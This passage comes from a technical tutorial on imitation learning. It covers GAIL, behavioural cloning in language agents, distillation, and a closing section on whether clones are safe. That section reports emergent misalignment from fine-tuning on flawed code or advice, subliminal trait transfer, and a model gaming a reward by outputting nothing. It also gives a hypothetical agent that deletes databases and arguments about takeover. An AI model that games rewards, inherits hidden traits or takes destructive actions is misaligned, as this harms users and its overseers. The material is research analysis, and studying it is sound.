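Ho and Ermon show that the order of the two optimisations, over cost functions and over policies, can be swapped. If a policy takes some action in some state more often than the expert does, a large enough cost on that state-action pair makes the policy arbitrarily worse than the expert. If it takes the action too rarely, a large negative cost does the same. Only a policy that matches the expert's frequency for every pair has a finite worst case. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is therefore an indirect way of matching how often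 the expert visits each state and takes each action there.

Exact matching is useless with a limited set of recordings, because it would forbid everything the recordings happen not to contain. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise differences more gently. If costs must be weighted sums of features, with weights of length at most 1, the penalty is the distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Their own choice gives the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. They estimate it by training a classifier D(s, a) to give the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner:

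$$\min_\pi\,\max_D\;\Big\{\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big) - \lambda H(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The method is known as GAIL, and training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust the classifier to separate these recordings from the expert's.
3. Treat log D as a cost and take a small reinforcement learning step to reduce it.

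Suppose the expert spends 90% of the time near the middle of the lane and 10% near the edge, while the learner spends 60% near the middle and 40% near the edge. Considering position alone, the ideal classifier assigns a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4 that a middle position came from the learner, and 0.8 for an edge position. The costs are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.92 and −0.22, so the next step moves the policy towards the middle, where the cost is lower. Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier's output is 0.5 and the cost is −0.69 everywhere.

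That final cost function contains no information about the task, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning. GAIL also loses the benefit Abbeel and Ng hoped for, because it produces no reward function that could be reused on a new road.

Matching visits also does not ensure that the learner avoids the worst mistakes. At the earlier fork, the learner that hit the divider 10% of the time has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.07 from the expert, using Ho and Ermon's definition, and the one that always went left has 0.33. This measure, like the log loss, therefore ranks the learner that crashes as better.

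### GAIL against cloning

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained experts by reinforcement learning on the true cost, then gave each imitation method the same small sets of demonstrations, with about 50 state-action pairs from each run. On three simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, GAIL always did better than cloning. On most of the harder ones, GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance with almost every amount of data. Cloning performed satisfactorily on four walking and running tasks once it had enough demonstrations. On Humanoid, it never exceeded 60% of expert performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every dataset. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, where an arm must touch a target.

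The comparison with GAIL may have understated how well cloning can perform. The cloned policies were trained only until their validation error stopped falling, and in later experiments on robot policies, stopping at that point was sometimes too early. Spencer and colleagues also had good results with plain cloning on similar tasks. GAIL's advantage was clearest when demonstrations were scarce.

But GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true cost function, whereas cloning needed none. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce this interaction.

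Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, point out that a learner with an inferred reward may have to explore every path to find the one that is rewarded, so in the worst case the amount of practice grows exponentially with the length of the task. A task with 20 steps and two choices at each has about a million paths. Starting practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations avoids most of this search, because the learner can improve one part of the task at a time. This requires putting the system into those states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a road.

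Training can also be unstable, because the policy and the classifier keep changing in response to each other. Ho and Ermon limited how far each step could change the policy, so that noisy estimates would not ruin it. Later methods add further safeguards, such as a penalty on sharp changes in the learned reward.

### When inferring a reward works better

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the two approaches in theory. If the expert follows a reward with d adjustable weights and actions have predictable effects, the error of their method shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Cloning achieves the same rate if a similarly simple formula describes the expert's policy. Computational requirements aside, reward inference is preferable when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated. In the grid, for example, 64 numbers describe the reward, but the best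 action can change from cell to cell. Cloning is preferable when the policy is simple and none of the candidate rewards would produce it. A driver who always brakes on seeing brake lights ahead follows a simple rule, but a reward based only on lanes and travel time could not explain it.

The expert's behaviour can also include choices that do not matter to the task. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that a learner can sometimes match the demonstrator's reward when cloning is impossible. If each question has many correct answers and the demonstrator picks among them unpredictably, a clone has to learn those picks. When the reward is known to belong to a small set, a learner only has to find correct answers, but it needs a method other than maximum likelihood to do so.

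A learner that cannot copy the expert in every situation needs to know which mistakes are serious. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that cannot recognise hand gestures at an intersection as a human driver can. The car will inevitably make some mistakes, and it has to try its actions, at least in simulation, to learn this. The log loss doesn't provide this information because it doesn't measure the consequences of actions.

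Practising from the expert's states may not help such a learner. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it is better to include starting states that good policies within the learner's abilities can reach. In their experiments on control and locomotion, extra data from less skilled runs helped when it covered those states.

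The most direct recent comparison with modern clones comes from Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*. They begin with a cloned diffusion policy and let it practise. From the demonstrations and the practice runs, they train a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions, and a reward model, which scores how much a predicted situation resembles the expert's. The robot then acts as follows:

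1. The clone proposes a plan of eight actions.
2. The system generates many small random corrections to the plan.
3. The world model predicts what each corrected plan would lead to.
4. The reward model scores these predictions, and another network estimates the value of what would follow.
5. The system concentrates its next corrections around the best ones, repeats the search a few times, carries out the first action, and plans again.

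From time to time, they also train the clone on the actions the search chose. The search thus supplies the labels that the expert supplies in DAgger, so no person has to label anything.

On 12 image-based manipulation tasks, SAILOR consistently outperformed diffusion policies cloned from the same demonstrations. It still performed better when the diffusion policies were trained on 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations. SAILOR also needed much less interaction with the environment than methods that use the learned reward to update the policy directly.

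Unlike the clones, SAILOR had practice runs and extra computation at each decision, so these results do not isolate the benefit of the learned reward. Its reward model also changes throughout training to detect the current policy's mistakes, much like GAIL's classifier. The experiments are good evidence that a robot can learn to recover from errors through practice and planning, without further human help. They are weaker evidence for Abbeel and Ng's original claim, because they did not test whether the learned reward still works when the task or environment changes.

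## Cloning in language models and language agents

With the text so far as the history and the next token as the action, language models learn to write with the same objective that trains the motorway car. For a text with tokens y₁, …, y_T, the model's probability is

$$p_\theta(y) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

so minimising the log loss on each next token makes the training texts as probable as possible. In the derivation for driving, every step also had an environment term, the probability of the next observation. In plain text this term is always 1, because the environment only appends the chosen token.

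### Writers as experts

The first stage of training, *pretraining*, applies this objective to a vast collection of text, so the experts are the people who wrote it. Sriraman and colleagues likewise describe the training corpus as demonstrations of human behaviour. The text seldom identifies its writer fully, so the model averages over the likely writers, as the clone in the box task averaged over the places where the prize might be. A prompt that reads like a careful legal opinion therefore shifts the model's predictions towards what careful lawyers would write.

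Supervised fine-tuning narrows the set of experts to demonstrators chosen by the developers. Developers pair each prompt, which serves as the goal, with a response, and usually compute the loss on the response alone.

The comparison with driving is inexact because a driver acts once per time step, while a writer does not choose tokens one by one from the text so far. Someone who writes that a bridge is closed may have just seen the bridge, or may have deleted an earlier sentence. Neither is recorded in the text, just as no microphone recorded the siren in the earlier driving example.

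When a language model generates plain text, the environment adds nothing between one token and the next. A *language agent* sends commands to a terminal, browser or other tool and receives outputs it did not generate, so the environment terms are unknown again, as they are in driving. Besides putting unfamiliar text into the history, a mistake can change the environment, for example by deleting a file that later commands need.

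### The agent's objective

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, write the agent's objective with the instruction, the past steps and the current observation as inputs. In the notation used so far, the loss for one trajectory is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, h_t).$$

Each action is a string of tokens, such as some reasoning followed by a command. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, therefore expand each term into a sum over the tokens y_{t,1}, y_{t,2}, … of that action:

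$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, h_t) \;=\; \sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_{t,j} \mid g, h_t, y_{t,<j}).$$

The sums include only tokens the agent wrote. In practice, a *mask* removes the others from the loss. The table shows this masking for a made-up trajectory, with rough token counts.

| Part | Text | Tokens | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Count the refunds in the sales file | 8 | No |
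| Action 1 | `grep -c refund sales.csv` | 9 | Yes |
| Output 1 | No such file or directory | 6 | No |
| Action 2 | The name may differ, so list the files: `ls` | 12 | Yes |
| Output 2 | `notes.txt sales_2026.csv` | 9 | No |
| Action 3 | `grep -c refund sales_2026.csv` | 12 | Yes |
| Output 3 | 14 | 1 | No |
| Action 4 | There are 14 refunds. | 6 | Yes |

The model is trained to predict 39 of the 63 tokens. The other 24 are masked, but the model still reads them as input, and it could not predict the file name in action 3 without output 2. Without the mask, the model would also be trained to make up file listings, which the computer supplies when the agent runs.

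The mask in the table keeps action 1, where the expert guessed a file name and was wrong. A student that copies the whole trajectory becomes more likely to guess too. A developer could mask that action as well and keep actions 2 and 3, which would teach the recovery without the mistake.

### Copying one's own successes

Trajectories can come from people, from a stronger model, or from the model being trained. People are slow and expensive, so agent developers often use a stronger model and discard the runs that fail. This filtering is called *rejection sampling*. When a model copies its own successful runs over several rounds, the method is called *expert iteration*. Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024), in *Aviary*, used it as follows:

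1. Clone a set of successful trajectories from a larger model.
2. Let the current model attempt the training tasks.
3. Keep the trajectories whose total reward exceeds a threshold.
4. Add them to the stored trajectories and fine-tune on the whole store with log loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Every update is ordinary cloning, but the filter brings in a reward. Let R(τ) be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives the gradient of the success rate:

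$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid g)\big].$$

Here log π_θ(τ | g) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the run's actions. Failed runs add nothing to the right-hand side, and successful runs add their ordinary cloning gradient. So the first small step of training on fresh, filtered runs points, on average, in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step.

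This is a crude form of reinforcement learning. The identity is no longer exact once the model moves away from the policy that produced the runs. Every action in a successful run gets the same credit, including the wrong file name in the example, and the model learns nothing from failed runs. Russo's result on cloning successes also applies here, so a round may hardly raise the success rate.

Narayanan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about manipulating DNA with software tools. Before training, it solved 1% of the tasks, so expert iteration alone would have had almost no successful runs to copy. Cloning 2,841 successful trajectories from a larger model greatly increased the share of tasks it solved, and eight rounds of expert iteration added another 14 percentage points. The final agent's runs were generally shorter and less varied than the demonstrations, which suggests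 that self-training had narrowed the agent to a subset of the possible methods.

The untrained agent could already solve 30% of the second set of tasks, which involved finding answers in scientific papers. Cloning 430 trajectories raised its score significantly, and expert iteration raised it a little further, to 72%. On both sets of tasks, most of the improvement came from cloning.

Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, followed cloning with reinforcement learning on fixed recordings. At each step, their agent writes a short summary of its progress and acts on that, the current observation and the current subtask, rather than reading its full history. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it completed 97% of unfamiliar tasks in a text-based household simulator, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.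 Zhen and colleagues report that cloning alone outperformed the earlier methods, so reinforcement learning cannot account for the whole gain. The summaries and more detailed demonstrations, annotated by another language model, probably contributed much of it.

### How much of a long trajectory to copy

Dang and colleagues cloned agents that work through a command line. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 59,407 trajectories from the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2, and cut each trajectory off after a fixed number of tokens. Each agent then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

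| Tokens kept | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The later parts of a trajectory often show the teacher recovering from errors, which recordings of competent drivers lack. As the cut-off rose from 4K to 16K, the number of attempts that succeeded after an error rose from 61 to 83. On one task, where an old program must fail to build before anyone can repair it, successes rose from two in eight to seven in eight.

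Longer trajectories also taught the agents to carry on when they should have stopped. The 8K agent solved a web-scraping task in all eight attempts, and the 16K agent in five. In some of its failures, the 16K agent had a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue, and broke the script while trying to correct it.

Dang and colleagues then trained in two stages, first on all trajectories up to 8K tokens and then on longer ones. They ranked the longer trajectories by the probability the 8K model assigned to the part it had not yet been trained on. The table gives the number of successful attempts, which typically varies by two or three between evaluations.

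| Long trajectories in the second stage | Up to 12K | Up to 16K |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage (all data at once) | 111 | 110 |
| All | 120 | 123 |
| Most probable 75% | 119 | 126 |
| Random 75% | 118 | 122 |
| Least probable 75% | 117 | 114 |
| Most probable 25% | 125 | 114 |
| Random 25% | 116 | 111 |
| Least probable 25% | 108 | 108 |

They conclude that selecting the right long trajectories matters more than training on all of them. But at 16K, the two-stage schedule alone accounts for 13 of the 16 additional successes. Selection made a clearer difference at 12K with only a quarter of the data. Using only the most probable half of the 16K trajectories also cut total training time from 51 hours to 39, with 122 successes.

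Agents trained on the least probable 75% of trajectories at 16K solved more distinct tasks at least once than agents trained on the most probable 75% (30 versus 26), but they solved fewer tasks reliably.

### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues started a dispute about what cloning teaches a language model ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning and "RL" is reinforcement learning). They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks, then tested it with changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and was tested on answering with "left", "right" and similar words.

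The table gives performance under the changed rules, with equal computation for both methods. For navigation, the figures are the share of correct steps.

| Task | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

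Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already been through some supervised fine-tuning. Without this step, every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attributed the failure to training prompts that never changed. If every prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore the rule without increasing its loss, just as the robot policies ignored instructions when each scene always came with the same task.

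One test used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A fine-tuned model was prompted to answer with numbers, but its answers were still scored against the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction.

They then replaced the command words with random ones in each training prompt and in some versions added written reasoning to the demonstrations. The table shows the results for one of their two models.

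| Training | Original commands | Commands renamed as symbols | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied commands | 91% | 84% | 9% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed commands, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. The reasoning came from a separate model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same task by reinforcement learning, so the cloned student benefited from that training too. Their reinforcement learning baseline was also weak with the other model, solving only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

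Longer training can also help a model generalise beyond the subjects in its training data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved in mathematics but gained little elsewhere and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on programming, although the training data covered neither subject. Many scores fell before they rose, so an early test would have suggested that the model was only memorising.

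The quality of the solutions made a large difference. Training on lower-quality solutions reduced the science score to 38%. Long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised it to 53%, perhaps because they showed habits such as checking a result and backtracking. Weaker models mostly copied the length of the solutions. Ren and colleagues also found that the training made models less safe.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning usually use different amounts of data. Their reinforcement learning runs used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on 12 sets of tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning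 on one solution per problem did worse.

Fine-tuning came close to reinforcement learning when both used the same number of correct solutions, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of attempts, closed the gap. Incorrect solutions may help because many of their steps are still right. Larger datasets also contained more of the rarely used solution methods, which the trained models then used on other tasks.

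Training on a mixture of 90% solutions from the reinforcement-trained version of the same model and 10% from a stronger model gave the best result, better than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still had to be run first to produce most of those solutions.

The scores may also partly reflect the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model fine-tuned on the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%, well below chance, probably because it was not answering in the expected form. The reinforcement-trained model scored 45.7%, and this test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between their averages.

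Together, the replies show that a model cloned with log loss can transfer what it learned, rather than only memorise, if its prompts vary and it gets enough training on good solutions. But in two of the three replies, the best solutions came mostly or entirely from models trained by reinforcement learning. These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is especially useful for discovering good behaviour, which cloning can then pass on. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that process images. It also traces the difference in generalisation to data, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples.

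The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the base model is weak and can do harm when it is strong. It also describes more elaborate ways of combining the two methods. These were reported to outperform fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but the advantage came from software bugs, and the simpler sequence did best once researchers fixed them.

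### On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* is the language-model counterpart of DAgger, with a teacher model as the expert:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes how probable it finds each token, given the text before it.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

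A common version minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence along the student's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid g, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid g, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

If the student wrote a token to which it gave probability 0.5 and the teacher gave only 0.05, that token adds ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3, to an estimate of the divergence, while a token to which both models gave the same probability adds nothing. The student thus learns where in the response it went wrong, whereas reinforcement learning often provides only one score for the whole response.

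The teacher can also score a response without the effort that DAgger requires from a human expert. Many versions train on fresh responses and then discard them, while DAgger keeps all its data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that fresh responses reveal the student's current errors but require repeated generation and scoring, and that some methods reuse older responses to save work. When the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, as with many commercial models, the teacher can supply corrections or critiques instead.

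Developers report large savings in computing time. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of Qwen3 got better results than with reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives a similar ratio for a mathematics model, 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920. These savings depend on already having a good teacher.

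The method can also pass on a style of working. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student model learned to reason more briefly, like its teacher, without losing performance. The student received no reward for solving the tasks.

A stronger teacher does not always help. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities the student has not already met in training, not just a higher test score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice for fixed demonstrations, because a small student may be unable to learn from a strong teacher's long solutions. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that a student learned more from the solutions of a model close to it than from those of a stronger one.

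Long responses are another difficulty. *On Policy Distillation* (jianyuh, 2026) summarises research in which a common token-by-token version of the method was brittle on long tasks. One possible reason is that the student can produce text so unlike the teacher's that the teacher's probabilities are no longer a good guide. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats the reliability of the teacher's guidance as a central question.

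On-policy distillation often outperforms fine-tuning even when the student and teacher have the same architecture, so the student's limited capacity cannot fully explain the advantage. Sriraman and colleagues proposed the noisy-expert theory, described earlier, to explain this result.

### How developers combine the stages

Published training recipes for language models now use cloning at several stages. Pretraining clones the people who wrote the training text, and supervised fine-tuning clones selected responses and agent trajectories. Reinforcement learning then improves the model on tasks whose outcomes can be checked, and distillation transfers the resulting abilities to other models. The Qwen3 Technical Report describes using a large teacher model to train smaller models on responses that the smaller models generated themselves.

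NVIDIA uses distillation to combine specialist models into one. Hugging Face reports that NVIDIA trained its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on the model's own responses, with token-by-token guidance from more than ten teachers, each trained for one domain through its own process. Developers can also train a model with a teacher and a reward at the same time, and LMSYS's training software supports this.

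## Whether an imitator is as safe as its expert

Some safety researchers regard cloning as one of the safest ways to train a capable system. Training on reward can produce a harmful way of scoring well that nobody foresaw, whereas cloning trains a policy only to act as its expert would. Paul Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, calls such a policy a "copycat". Its main attraction is that it would not devise a plan to take over the world unless the person it copied would do so. The argument runs as follows:

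1. The expert behaves acceptably.
2. The clone's average error, measured in the expert's situations, is small.
3. A small average error leads to similar consequences.
4. Therefore the clone behaves acceptably.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to existential risk. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person.

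Their conclusion covers only extinction, so it could be true of a clone that defrauds customers or crashes cars. Past behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do with far more power, since nobody has had the opportunity to take total control. A clone with that power would have to extrapolate beyond its training data, as a driving clone does when its car has strayed halfway across the line.

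### Faults in the demonstrations

Log loss scores honest and dishonest actions the same way. If a salesperson lies in 5% of recorded answers, a perfect clone lies in 5% of its own. If a developer filters the recordings with a checker that catches nine lies in ten and discards nothing else, lies fall to about 0.5% of the remaining answers. But these are the lies the checker missed, so the clone learns the kind that is hardest to detect. It is also hard for a learner to work out what the expert would have done without its faults. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of recordings this takes can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

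Faults can also spread to situations the demonstrations never covered. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the flawed code as well as on the flaws themselves.

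Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, counting answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any subject caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

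To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they associate with a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This fits the earlier account of language models as averages over likely writers, because unexplained bad advice is evidence of an ill-meaning writer, who would also answer other questions badly.

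The effect has limits. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, so most of their answers were still acceptable. Wang and colleagues used about 200 benign examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. When they fine-tuned on text written by people instead of answers generated to be wrong, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

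### Subliminal learning

Even demonstrations with no visible fault can transmit a trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. Have it continue short lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
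3. Fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the number lists with log loss. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they let all its weights change freely, but 87% of the time when they restricted each weight matrix's change to a single direction, a common way to save memory. Penalising large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, although developers often use such restrictions to limit side effects. With far more data, Feng and colleagues also produced subliminal learning through unrestricted training, contrary to an earlier study's conclusion that it was an artefact of restricted updates.

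*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εu, where θ₀ is the shared starting point, u is a direction of length 1 and ε is how far the teacher has moved. If training on the number lists changes the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta\cdot u.$$

For a small enough step, this is negative whenever δ points even partly in the direction u. The student then moves towards the teacher as a whole, including the change that made the teacher prefer cats. There is no reason to expect a student with a different starting point to move in a matching direction. Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

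*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard procedure produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. The procedure failed to transfer a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans. The evidence so far is therefore mostly about simple preferences.

Inheriting a teacher's traits does no harm if the teacher is acceptable in every respect. It is dangerous when developers use a flawed teacher and rely on filtering its outputs, for example by keeping only an agent's successful runs, because training on an output that passes every check on its content can still move the student towards the teacher's flaws.

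### When the clone cannot match its expert

It may be impossible to make a clone's average error small. Christiano gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, although we want it to stack the blocks slowly. The reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, for instance, is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for one that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does that.

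Christiano sees the same problem in Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he points out that the reward in their algorithm acts as a classifier separating the expert from the learner. On this reading, the algorithm is a form of imitation, even though it uses reinforcement learning, and it reproduces every quirk of the expert that the features can measure. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier may identify the person by the star alone. The learner then chases stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the person's score another way.

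In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes as a remedy that the person adapt as well. The person always completes the task, but makes the result look as much like the AI's attempts as possible, for example by leaving the stars alone. The AI learns to imitate the person, while a classifier learns to tell them apart. This process doesn't train the AI to bring about an outcome in the world, which is the safety advantage Christiano wants to keep. But the method can teach only tasks that both can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the robot learns neither. The person must also understand the classifier well enough to know what to change.

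### One step in a million

A clone with a tiny average error can still be unsafe. Suppose an agent runs commands on company computers, and its expert never deletes the main database. The clone matches the expert except that, at every step, it has a one-in-a-million probability of deleting the database. This adds −ln(1 − 10⁻⁶), or about 0.000001 nats per step, to its log loss. If the loss typically varies by 1 nat between steps, a test on 100,000 held-out steps has a sampling error of about 0.003 nats, which is 3,000 times the added loss, so the test could not detect it. Yet 10,000 copies of the agent, each taking 1,000 steps a day, would delete about ten databases a day.

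Omitting a rare action can be just as serious. Suppose the expert presses an emergency stop once in a million steps, and the clone gives that action a probability of only 0.1% when it is needed. The loss on that step is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.0000069 to the average loss per step, but the clone fails to stop in 99.9% of such emergencies. If the clone always took its most probable action, it would avoid the deletion but still miss the stop. In both examples a single step causes the harm, without compounding error.

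Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning covers such cases, but it grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. In the earlier example, with a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the clone could depart from its expert in up to 3.4% of runs. If the worst departure loses 10,000 times the reward of an ordinary run, the bound on the average loss per run is about 340 times that reward. Lowering the bound to 1% of an ordinary run's reward would take about 34 million demonstrations.

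Later training can also make a rare action common. Developers often improve a clone by reinforcement learning while limiting its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original clone. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this limit may not keep the system close to the expert. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to nearly one produces a divergence from the clone of about ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats. If the expert never takes that action, the system's divergence from the expert is infinite, but the limit applies only to its divergence from the clone.

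They tested this with the language model Mixtral as a teacher. The reward was how positive a simulated student's replies sounded, and total divergence was limited to 20 nats over a whole conversation. The model learned to output nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which was a good enough score. Another language model rated the original teacher higher in 88.7% of comparisons. The harm was trivial, but a small total divergence had allowed a complete change in behaviour.

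### Asking the expert when in doubt

A clone could ask for help whenever it is unsure, and so avoid actions its expert would never take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove guarantees for such an imitator, even in an environment that never resets, where a crash can't be undone.

The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a probability based on the demonstrator's actions so far. At every step it does the following:

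1. Rank the models by probability, and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The number α is a small threshold set in advance.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these plausible models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, let the demonstrator choose.

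For example, suppose two models of a driver are plausible:

| | Keep lane | Brake | Swerve | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | – |
| Imitator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

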